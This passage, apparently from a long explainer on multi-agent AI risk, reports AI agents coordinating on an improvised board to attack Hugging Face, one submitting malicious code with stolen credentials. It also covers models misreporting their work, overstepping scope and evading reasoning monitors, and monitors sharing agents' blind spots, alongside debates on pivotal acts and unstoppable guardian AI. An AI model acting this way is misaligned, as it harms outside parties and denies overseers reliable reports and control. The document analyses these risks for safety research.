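The jump from 20% to over 90% doesn't show whether the group changed what agents were willing to do. Perhaps nearly all of them would have attacked Hugging Face from the start if they had known how, and they merely learned how from the board. Or perhaps most would have held back if they hadn't seen hundreds of others going ahead.

An experimenter could test this by giving copies of one model the same impossible task in three different situations. Some would work alone. Others would also work alone, but would come across a file describing the opening that somebody had found. The remaining agents would read the same description on a board full of agents that were already using it. The percentages below are invented, and show how often agents would join an attack under each explanation:

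| Situation | The group adds nothing | The group supplies information | The group changes agents' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Alone, with the file | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| On the board | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first two cases, the agents were willing to attack all along, so the obvious remedy would be to train each one to respect its limits. In the last case, a developer that tested each agent only on its own would think the agents were fairly safe, even if it showed them the opening.

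The available evidence slightly favours the middle column. Nearly all of the 100 agents in the classification gave a reason of their own for joining, such as curiosity about the grader. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. But the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones it acted on, and an agent would have found it hard to ignore that everyone around it was doing the same thing. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such an experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident.

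A few days before the attack, OpenAI accidentally ran something like an experiment. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared service, which erased all their messages. It restarted its tests the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving each other notes again on a new board. About five hours later, another agent started the main board without knowing about that one.

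This looks much like one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. Stopping the agent that started the board would have achieved little, since another was about to do the same. But the process was robust largely because the agents were copies. OpenAI found that the research model had learned in training to use improvised channels, probably because it had also been trained to work with other agents through an official tool. Erasing the messages did not remove that habit. Retraining the model could remove it from every copy at once, whereas no one can retrain all the companies in Critch's production web.

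A flaw of this kind belongs to the individual model, but testing one agent alone won't reveal it, because an agent that does whatever strangers ask behaves well when no strangers are present. OpenAI now plans to include more interactions between agents in its training and tests, so that models learn to resist messages from unverified channels.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

Copies can also fail together without communicating, which is why Drexler's checkers need to be varied. Suppose a company has five AI reviewers check its software, and each misses 10% of errors. The chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, if they miss errors independently, but one in ten if they are identical and so miss the same errors.

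Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, and the other half are independent:

| Share of each reviewer's misses due to a common blind spot | Errors that all five miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

The independent half almost disappears when five reviewers check the work, but the common half remains, and adding fifty more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't reduce it.

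Every reviewer in the table catches 90% of errors, so testing any one of them would give the same score in all three rows. The company has to compare which errors they miss. A reviewer that caught every error would also solve the problem, but people use several reviewers because they don't have one that does.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from an Australian research organisation, calls this kind of failure *monoculture collapse* and warns that using models from different companies may not prevent it, since developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. It describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was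 greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to trust as reviewers.

Hundreds of agents on OpenAI's message board shared a false belief that OpenAI was using a particular grader, and agents planned much of their work around it. Their agreement was weak evidence, because they were mostly copies of one model that had read the same paper. If one agent had questioned the belief, the attack might have seemed pointless.

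The investigation ran into a similar difficulty. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since the agent had obtained approval from the message board.

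The researchers saw no sign that either analyst was lying. The episode is still a good reason to be careful with automated monitoring, a large part of OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack. OpenAI says the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that would probably have been early enough. But a monitor may be least reliable when it shares the mistaken assumptions of the agents it watches, so monitors also need variety, along with simple fixed rules and some human checks.

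### Failures in ordinary teams

Most groups of agents do more routine work than this, such as writing software or answering research questions. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined such groups, starting with five popular systems and more than 150 tasks and later expanding to seven systems. Human experts read the agents' conversations and identified fourteen kinds of failure, which the researchers grouped into three categories.

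*System design* was the largest category, with roughly two in five failures. It includes cases where agents ignore the task's requirements, repeat steps or don't know when to stop. About a third of failures were *inter-agent misalignment*, in which agents withhold information, ignore one another or fail to ask for clarification. The remaining quarter or so were *verification* failures, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly. The exact shares changed between versions of the paper.

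The study's categories don't separate group failures from individual ones, so we can't conclude that groups cause a third of the failures and individual agents cause the rest. An agent that repeats a step has made a mistake it could make alone, even though the researchers count this under system design. Inter-agent misalignment includes an agent saying it will do one thing and doing another, which it could also do alone. When one agent withholds a fact that another needs, we could reasonably blame the agent, or the person who never told it what the other was doing. The study is most useful as a list of things to check. Its percentages come from particular systems built on older models, so the shares may be quite different today.

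Comparing the same model alone and in a team is a better way to isolate the effect of the group. Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covers 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. With a fixed budget, some teams outperformed a single agent, but on average teams did slightly worse. How far mistakes spread depended on how the agents were connected. A developer could therefore cause or prevent some failures by rearranging a team without changing any of its members.

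Teams of AI agents can outperform single agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a multi-agent version of Claude scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. A team can also use more computing power on a question than one agent does, so this figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from working together. The test also measured only how well the agents did their jobs, not whether a model that respects its limits when alone will continue to do so among hundreds of others.

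Existing safety tests don't help much with that. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 such tests and defined multi-agent risks as dangers that come from the interaction of agents and that tests of single agents can't predict. The limits of single-agent tests are therefore partly a matter of definition, but the survey also found a problem with judging agents one at a time. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety tests and compared the resulting rankings. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.10, which is no better than chance. The four tests covered three different kinds of risk, so a model can be good at avoiding one danger and bad at avoiding another. A developer that wants to fix every agent before the agents interact would first need to know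 which of these dangers matters when they interact.

### The people running the agents

Some of the failures at OpenAI were made by staff rather than by a single agent or the group of agents. According to OpenAI's timeline, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led staff to a test in which agents were communicating in this way, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. When the service broke down in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not see the board's importance. OpenAI fixed the security hole it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

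This resembles the clinic in Critch's example, because nobody seems to have had the job of putting the warnings together. Better-behaved agents would have made that lapse harmless this time. OpenAI has since said that unauthorised coordination between agents should by itself trigger an investigation, and it is building a way to stop every test of a given type at once. It is also specifying which teams must respond and who can decide to halt the work.

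## Whether the market will solve one problem and neglect the other

OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by changing how it trains, tests and monitors its own agents. It had a commercial reason, since few customers want an agent that might break into another company. In 2020, Critch forecast that companies would do a lot of this kind of work without encouragement from people worried about extinction. He expected them to neglect cooperation between AI systems that serve different people, and he thought failures of cooperation were more likely to kill everyone.

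His advice to researchers depends heavily on this forecast. Kosoy pointed out that if companies will align individual systems in time, researchers should work on aligning AI with society as a whole. If individual alignment is the hard part and the rest becomes easy afterwards, they should work on individual alignment instead.

### What companies would pay for

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that most of the world economy consists of selling to individual people and companies, so anyone who can make an AI system do what a customer wants will find a buyer. He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem. In his view, universities had neglected alignment only because AI wasn't yet very profitable.

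He said much the same about *robustness*, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change. A self-driving car trained on dry roads has to cope with rain, or at least detect it and pull over. Critch saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would forget about robustness.

He thought transparency would take longer to become profitable. In 2020 he knew of no technology company that was beating its rivals with better tools for seeing inside its models, and he saw no advertisements for "transparency engineers". He expected such engineers to be in high demand within ten years, once companies needed to understand their systems better before they could release the next product. He hoped fairness and accountability would become profitable too. That would leave the problems that are both hard and unprofitable, especially cooperation between the systems of rival companies and countries.

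Two months later Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields for how neglected they had been, were and would be. He called the scores entirely subjective. Eight of them were:

| Research area | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
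| Robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch's neglect scores depended on whether a company could make money from the results, not simply on whether the research concerned one AI system or many. He expected no neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning by 2030, because he thought companies would use it to run fleets of machines that interact very quickly. The most neglected field was agent foundations, which he classed as work on a single AI system. He didn't expect researchers in multi-agent learning to become more civic-minded, and even research on cooperation might help machines work with one another and leave people out.

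Legal liability gives companies another reason to work on harms that can be traced to a single firm. A court can make a firm pay if its agent drains a reservoir, but it is much harder to say who is responsible if thirty firms' agents each take slightly too much water. Critch expected developers to deal with the first kind of harm well enough to sell their products legally, and expected the second kind to become urgent very soon afterwards.

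He didn't think this neglect was inevitable, because companies also respond to what he called *governance demand*, which is pressure from governments, employees and the public. Researchers can strengthen this demand by showing that companies could meet it. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary methods are ten years away than when they are one year away.

### Does alignment bring the danger forward?

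In the same post, Critch made the more controversial claim that alignment research is generally unhelpful for preventing extinction, apart from what researchers learn by doing it. He reasoned that better alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about their use.

Christiano replied that this depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Critch seemed to assume that companies wait until a system reaches a fixed level of reliability, but Christiano thought they were more likely to weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed.

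Suppose a system scores 50 for reliability and 40 for speed, and normally gains 10 points of reliability and 5 of speed each year. Alignment research then raises the yearly gain in reliability to 15:

| The company releases the system when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 70 | 24 months, reliability 70 | 16 months, reliability 70 |
| Reliability and speed add up to 120 | 24 months, reliability 70 | 18 months, reliability 72.5 |

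The research brings the release forward under both rules, but under Christiano's rule people also get a more reliable system. Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

Another commenter on Critch's post, Nisan, doubted that companies would wait for good alignment. They might release systems with "slipshod alignment", good enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. In that case, less alignment research would make the released systems worse without delaying them much. Nisan also thought better alignment methods would make it easier for governments to ban products that do things nobody wants.

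Shah made a related point about Critch's own plan. Suppose a government requires that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. To comply, developers would need a way to train chatbots to avoid this deception and to make sure they still avoid it in new situations. Both would come from research that Critch had rated as barely useful for preventing extinction.

The history of preference learning is a rough test of Critch's claim. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others published a method in which people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, and the system learns from their choices. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT was very successful, and rivals hurried to release their own chatbots. So a technique from alignment researchers helped companies sell powerful AI, and probably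 made them compete harder.

It is less clear that governments lost useful time. They had done little about advanced AI before ChatGPT, and they held their first international summit on AI safety a year after its release. Extra years before deployment help only if people use them to prepare, and people may not start until they have seen what the technology can do. Critch's claim would be much stronger if governments were already negotiating a treaty and needed two more years to finish.

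### What customers have received

Critch was right that companies would pay for single-agent alignment. Preference learning was an academic speciality in 2017, and every major chatbot developer now uses some form of it. AI companies rarely say how much they spend on alignment, so it is hard to tell how much of this investment goes beyond what current products need. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

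But companies can spend a lot on a problem without solving it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had been aiming for an October launch. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. If Ruth's assistant had these faults, it might send Amir the contract without asking Paul, then tell Ruth that Paul had agreed.

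Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle but stops when the obstacle is someone else's access restriction. In the argument from profit, Critch treats doing what the customer wants as a single thing for companies to improve, but in practice they can improve one part of it and make another worse.

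OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still good evidence for Critch's view. The company gave up a major launch one day before its annual developer conference because the model wasn't aligned well enough. We can't tell how much of the motive was commercial, since the company was also under intense public scrutiny after a summer of incidents.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said that the model's documents and spreadsheets followed the user's directions more closely, and that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known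 obstacles when it reported on its work. thezvi thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenges get harder.

Omitting an obstacle is close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI apparently judged the new model good enough overall, even though it was worse in this respect than the one customers already had. That decision looks more like Christiano's rule than Critch's. Nisan's prediction seems too pessimistic about OpenAI, which did hold one model back, but the standard for selling a model is much lower than the standard for preventing a catastrophe.

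A calculation by Critch shows how large the difference could be. Suppose people run an AI operation a million times, and any run could cause a disaster. To be just 55% sure of avoiding disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that each run is safe. A customer might be delighted with an agent that stays within its limits 99.9% of the time, but that agent would overstep them about a thousand times in a million tasks. Nearly all of these breaches would be harmless, so the agent could keep selling well until one caused a disaster.

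Customer demand also does little to discipline systems that customers don't use, and the most capable systems may spend months inside a company before customers get access. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never intended to release. When one of its agents slipped past internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, and it later resumed after cutting off their internet access. It had strong reasons to do this, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits, but these differ from the incentive Critch described.

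Transparency is developing roughly as Critch predicted. Anthropic has advertised for interpretability researchers and engineers for years, and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million from investors in 2025. But companies still don't compete for customers mainly on how well they understand their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with better results on demanding tasks for less money. One useful kind of transparency may also be getting worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. His forecast for interpretability runs to 2030, so it is too early to say whether commercial interest will produce tools that work on such models.

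### Who pays for agents to get along?

Companies have put a good deal of work into connecting agents. In November 2024 Anthropic published MCP, which connects models to tools, and in April 2025 Google published A2A, which lets agents send each other messages. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that many rival companies support, now hosts both protocols. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents act securely for their users and work together across different systems.

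The cooperation between rival companies and a government on multi-agent technology mainly helps people who use agents, so it contradicts Critch less than it first seems to. A common protocol lets Ruth's assistant hire a specialist from another company, and better security stops a thief from impersonating her. Ruth will pay for both, but neither protects the neighbours.

German petrol stations show the difference. Their pricing algorithms raised profit margins without needing a common protocol, and a better protocol wouldn't help drivers. It might even make it easier for the stations to fix prices. Drivers would gladly pay for agents that never collude, but the stations buy the pricing software, and such agents would lower the stations' profits.

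Companies do work on preventing harm to outsiders when everyone can see whose agents caused it. OpenAI's training plans after the July attack are multi-agent safety work, and the company has obvious business reasons for them. This shows that companies don't neglect every danger from groups of agents. But Critch's distinction between harm with one responsible party and harm with many can still explain the case, because all the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI.

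The July attack also supports his worry about profitable multi-agent research. Training in teamwork probably led agents to start the message board, and that training presumably had a commercial purpose, since teams of agents are useful. OpenAI had invested in making agents cooperate before it had worked out when they should refuse to.

Most of the support for research on harm between different people's agents still seems to come from outside the market. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the survey by Hammond and colleagues, is a charity that began in 2021 with a $15 million endowment. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since its researchers wrote the papers on patchwork AGI and on delegation, which discuss liability and dangers from whole networks of agents. These papers show that a large company will fund some research on the problem, but not that it will give up sales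 to solve it.

Christiano had doubted that this required much separate technical research. He argued that if AI systems can serve individuals, they can also serve firms and governments and represent people in markets and democracies. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, partly by making it easy for other people to see that they are fair and beneficial. Customers might well pay for some of this, since a negotiating agent is more useful if the other side trusts it. They have less reason to pay for fairness to people who aren't in the negotiation.

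Companies that run marketplaces may be the most serious challenge to Critch's forecast. The owner of a marketplace for AI agents loses business if the agents constantly cheat one another, so it has a reason to check identities, settle disputes and expel offenders. The owner would then be selling cooperation between different stakeholders, which Critch thought nobody would find profitable enough. But the owner earns money from buyers and sellers, so it has little to gain by protecting outsiders from a deal that suits both.

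Outsiders therefore depend mainly on governance demand, which has been weak so far. The White House accord, for instance, covers only each company's own models. Pressure for rules can also produce bad ones. Daniel Filan, another commenter on Critch's post, warned that established companies often shape regulations to be lenient to themselves and strict with newcomers. A safety certificate for agents might keep small developers out of the market without making anyone safer.

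Critch gave accountability a neglect score of 5 for 2030, so he expected some progress on it even if companies ignored the hardest parts. If developers are routinely testing their agents alongside competitors' agents for harm to outsiders by then, before any law or regulator requires it, Critch will have underestimated what companies do voluntarily.

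## Whether to build AI that people cannot stop as a defence against other AI

If companies neglect the harm that many agents do together, and governments are slow to make them care, someone else has to prevent the worst outcomes. Some people have proposed building an AI system powerful enough to find and stop dangerous AI everywhere, without waiting for customers or treaties. But a system that strong might itself be prepotent, meaning that it would transform the Earth and nobody could stop it.

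### What Critch rules out

In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger ask whether people could ever run prepotent AI as safely as the most reliable human organisations, and keep doing so indefinitely. They write that trying to do this would seem "an unnecessary risk from many perspectives", and that developing any of the capabilities that could make AI prepotent would carry a "highly objectionable risk". But they don't quite rule it out, because if AI researchers as a whole became deeply engaged in preserving human life, perhaps people could eventually hand the Earth over to such a system and survive.

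One reader took *ARCHES* to say that people should perhaps never build prepotent AI, even to defend themselves against other AI. Another found many reasons in it to think prepotent AI dangerous, but no decisive argument that building it is more dangerous than doing without it. The second reading seems fair, because *ARCHES* describes the risk of building such a system in detail but doesn't weigh it against the risk that somebody else's system kills everyone first.

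Critch was much firmer when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute later in 2020. "We should never make prepotent AI," he said. He knew lots of people who thought humanity's best option was a machine that controlled the Earth and protected people from their own destructiveness. He granted that their reasoning made sense, but thought the attempt was far too risky: "If we aim and miss, we definitely, definitely die." He also discussed a narrower plan to make the first system so powerful that it stopped anyone from building a second, which he called logically valid but politically and socially "crazy".

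His objection is therefore about the odds and the politics. He acknowledged that he might be the confused one, and that aligning prepotent AI might be easy.

### Nannies and pivotal acts

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made one of the earliest detailed proposals for a guardian. He asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a large force of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and help end disease and scarcity in the meantime.

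Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. It would avoid anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years.

Yudkowsky proposes a single event, which he calls a *pivotal act*. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) explains the term as one large act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI system burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.

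He chose something so drastic because he thinks milder acts wouldn't work. Using a chatbot to post well-argued scientific comments online might improve public debate, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source project from doing it a year later. Stopping every other developer takes a lot of power, and a system with that much power can't be safe merely because it is weak.

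Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take "pivotal act" to mean "deploy AGI to take over the world". In Mayer's example, which has no central controller, machine learning researchers become omniscient and would presumably know better than to build AI that kills everyone. The example widens the definition, but nobody knows how to make researchers omniscient, and a machine that could do it might have to be as powerful as one that burns chips.

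All these proposals stem from a worry about whoever builds dangerous AI next. Suppose five groups are close to building AI that could kill everyone, and only one of them is careful. If the careful group stops, the other four are still a danger. If it builds the AI first, it may have a few months to stop them. But the caution that makes it want to act also makes it spend time checking its work, so it will probably be slower than the others.

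### Who holds the switch?

Not all of these plans need AI beyond human control. Suppose a laboratory's system burns the world's GPUs and then waits for instructions, and the staff can switch it off at any time. Rival laboratories and most governments couldn't stop it, but it wouldn't be prepotent, because the staff could stop it and people could undo its effects by building new chips. Yudkowsky has had roughly this kind of system in mind, one that performs a limited task and lets its makers shut it down.

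But if people can build new chips, the act only delays the danger. A lasting defence needs somebody or something to keep watch, as the Nanny would. Goertzel's design is hard to classify as AI that people can or cannot stop. The Nanny is supposed to stop if nearly everyone wants it to, but it would do so because of its own inhibitions. If those failed, people would have no other way to make it stop.

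The best reason to build a defensive AI that nobody can stop, rather than one that only a few people can stop, seems to be that anyone able to switch it off becomes a target. A government could arrest the staff who have that power, and a hostile AI system could threaten them, deceive them or persuade them to switch the defensive AI off.

There are compromises, though. Suppose five people in different countries hold keys to the guardian. An attacker has a 10% chance of winning over each of them. If the guardian goes wrong, each also has a 10% chance of failing to act. If all these chances are independent, the result depends on how many keys it takes to switch the system off:

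| Keys needed | Attacker switches off a good guardian | People fail to switch off a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

Critch and Krueger suggest something like the first row, in which each member of a diverse committee could start a shutdown. That is sensible for most AI, because an unnecessary shutdown usually does little harm. For a guardian, the middle row looks better. Its weakness is that the keyholders may not be independent, since an AI system persuasive enough to win over one might win over three by the same method.

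### Aiming and missing

For the Future of Life Institute, Critch compared the Earth to a panel of knobs. Human survival depends on nearly all of them, and people already set some badly. While people control the panel, they can turn the knobs back, and he thought there was still hope of doing this with the climate. If a guardian AI took over the panel and had one setting wrong, people could not correct it.

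He also values having many off switches in different hands. If a disaster destroyed half of humanity, the other half would probably notice and respond, whereas one mistake by a single guardian could harm everyone.

This is a good argument against overconfidence, but extinction caused by a rival's AI would be just as irreversible. Critch said that decentralised forces could already easily destroy the world, and that this would be harder for a central one. Someone who fears those forces enough might accept a single point of failure to restrain them.

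The builders also have to judge their own work correctly, and they cannot safely test the system's effects on the whole world before deploying it. In one of the routes to extinction in *ARCHES*, a team knows its system is prepotent and wants to use it for some permanent good. The team overestimates how well it has aligned the system, perhaps because the system has deceived it.

In another of Critch and Krueger's routes, developers who would normally care about human welfare deploy the system because of a morally confusing argument. They add that an AI system might produce the argument. If a misaligned system were trying to get its developers to release it, telling them that a reckless rival was three weeks away would be about as effective an argument as it could make.

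The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of teams. Critch said he wouldn't worry about one of ten laboratories succeeding if all ten were looking for principles that would keep AI in general from destroying the world. If all ten were planning a safe takeover, he would worry that one of them would wrongly think it had worked out how. If each had an independent 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is about 40%. The teams that correctly held back couldn't protect anyone from one that went ahead by mistake.

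An unstoppable guardian also raises the question of consent. Ruth's neighbours had no say over her tenant, but they could complain to her or to the council. Complaints about an unstoppable guardian would achieve nothing if it ignored them. Critch thought that some people would be frightened of such a system even if it looked after everyone, and that their fear might itself be a harm. Perry suggested that prepotence might be incompatible with alignment, and Critch agreed that this was possible. After enough reflection on human autonomy, people might conclude that anything they can't stop is fundamentally wrong.

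Goertzel's rule about majorities is meant to deal with this. It would give most people some protection, but would give none to a minority that the majority was happy to see mistreated. A supporter could reply that reckless developers don't ask for anyone's consent either. That is true, and it makes the guardian easier to excuse in an emergency, but a guardian that stays in charge for 200 years is much harder to justify.

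### Would planning a pivotal act make a race worse?

Two years after *ARCHES*, Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan of this kind does harm before anyone builds anything. The example is a hypothetical institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, which includes violating other people's property rights or threatening to.

Other laboratories would hear about the plan, fear that the institution might destroy the world by accident, and become desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The institution would also have to hire people willing to take drastic action against other companies. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch asks readers to consider this as the chief executive would, since someone willing to cross boundaries for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against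 their own employer.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models the first of these worries as a simple game in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. The author used software for the algebra and warned that the results needed checking, but a version with invented numbers is easy to work out by hand.

Suppose a new AI system has a 60% chance of killing everyone, which both developers value at −1. A developer values being first with a safe system at 1. It values both the present situation and a rival's safe system at 0. If the first safe system immediately stops all other AI projects, the world takes the 60% risk only once. Without a pivotal act, the slower developer carries on and the world takes the risk again:

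| | Other holds back | Other races, and the first safe system stops the rest | Other races, and nobody stops anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Race | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.76 |

Without a pivotal act, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. But with one, a developer that expects the other to race does better by racing too, because the world will face the 60% risk anyway and racing gives the developer a chance to win. Fear that the other will race is then enough to start a race that neither side wanted, as Critch says.

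The same numbers also support Yudkowsky's plan. If both developers race, a pivotal act lowers the chance of extinction from 84% to 60%. They may race anyway because they underestimate the danger. If both believe the risk is only 10%, racing is the better choice in every column of the table. In that case, the plan doesn't cause the race and may limit the damage. So Critch's argument is strongest if developers understand how dangerous their work is, but Yudkowsky has long thought that most of them don't.

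In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch noted with relief that the most successful AI laboratories of 2022 did not seem to share the pivotal act philosophy. That doesn't tell us much about whether the argument is sound, and a laboratory that did intend to burn its rivals' chips would have good reason to keep it secret.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

The unnamed reader who found no comparison in *ARCHES* was asking for something fairly simple. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's AI kills everyone if nobody builds a guardian. Let *s* be the chance that a guardian would block the rival, and *r* the chance that people can't survive the guardian itself. If nobody builds it, the risk is *q*. If somebody does, the risk is

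*r + (1 − r)(1 − s)q*

because either the guardian kills everyone, or it doesn't but fails to stop the rival. Building lowers the total risk only if

*r < sq / (1 − (1 − s)q)*

The right-hand side is the most dangerous guardian worth building. If the guardian would block a rival 90% of the time, the limit depends on *q* like this:

| Risk from rivals without a guardian | Highest acceptable risk from the guardian |
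|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 95% | 94% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows *q*, *s* or *r*, but they explain much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone on the current course. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that could perform a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. For someone in the bottom row, that risk is well worth taking. Critch puts *r* very high, because he expects almost any prepotent AI that people could make to be unsurvivable. If *r* is near 90%, for example, building a guardian is a terrible idea in every row but the last.

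The comparison changes again if people could instead build a defence that they can switch off. Suppose rivals pose a 20% risk, which this defence would cut to 5% and a working guardian would cut to 2%. The guardian would then improve on the switchable defence by at most three percentage points, and the highest acceptable risk from the guardian would fall from 18% to about 3%. A team that was 95% sure of its alignment work would therefore be wrong to build the guardian.

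This will not persuade someone who doubts that controllable defences work. If rivals pose a 95% risk and a controllable defence cuts it only to 90%, the limit is still 89%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and Critch and Krueger's question about building beneficial AI that people can stop is a substantive one.

The formula also understates the risk of building a guardian, because it assumes that a team that decides to build one has it immediately. Suppose the guardian carries a 10% risk, well under the limit of 18%. With *q* at 20%, building it would lower the total risk to 12%. But suppose the plan also starts a race that raises the risk from rivals to 30%, and the team has only an even chance of finishing in time. The total risk is then 21%, slightly higher than the 20% if the team had never started.

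The calculation also leaves out every harm except extinction, so a guardian that kept everyone alive under rules most of them hated would count as a complete success.

### Defences that people can switch off

Defences under human control can make prepotence harder to reach, but they cannot beat a system that is already prepotent, because by definition people cannot stop such a system, even with the help of those defences. A system that could overwhelm humanity today might fail against people with secure computers and good AI of their own, and so would not be prepotent. These defences therefore have to be in place before any system becomes prepotent. The same is true to some extent of an unstoppable guardian, which might lose if it arrived second.

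Critch and Krueger describe one such defence, an *existential safety system*, as a somewhat autonomous unit of people, automated tools or both, whose main purpose is to protect the public from risks to human survival. It might track where people are acquiring the means to build something destructive, forecast dangerous technologies, or warn of conflicts between states, companies or AI systems in time for diplomats to step in. It might also help issue shutdown commands to automated systems that had become dangerous. They think some government agencies may already qualify.

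Three of these jobs end in a warning to human authorities. This is reassuring because people keep the power to decide, but a warning that comes too late is useless. The shutdown job is closer to real defence, but it needs machines that obey the command, and an AI system that had escaped to hidden computers might not obey it.

Such a unit could also abuse its power. Anyone able to monitor factories and switch off machines worldwide would have enormous influence. Critch and Krueger therefore expect strong pressure to let many countries help govern the unit. If those countries can't agree, nobody builds it, and the world either lives with more danger or gives up valuable activities that are unsafe without it.

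Critch later sketched a more forceful version, an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He admitted that the example needed a lot more detail. He used it to distinguish a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the system on everyone, from what he calls a *pivotal process*, in which several states and companies each build part of it in their own territory. Such a process can move in small steps and causes less alarm, though he did not promise that humanity would manage it.

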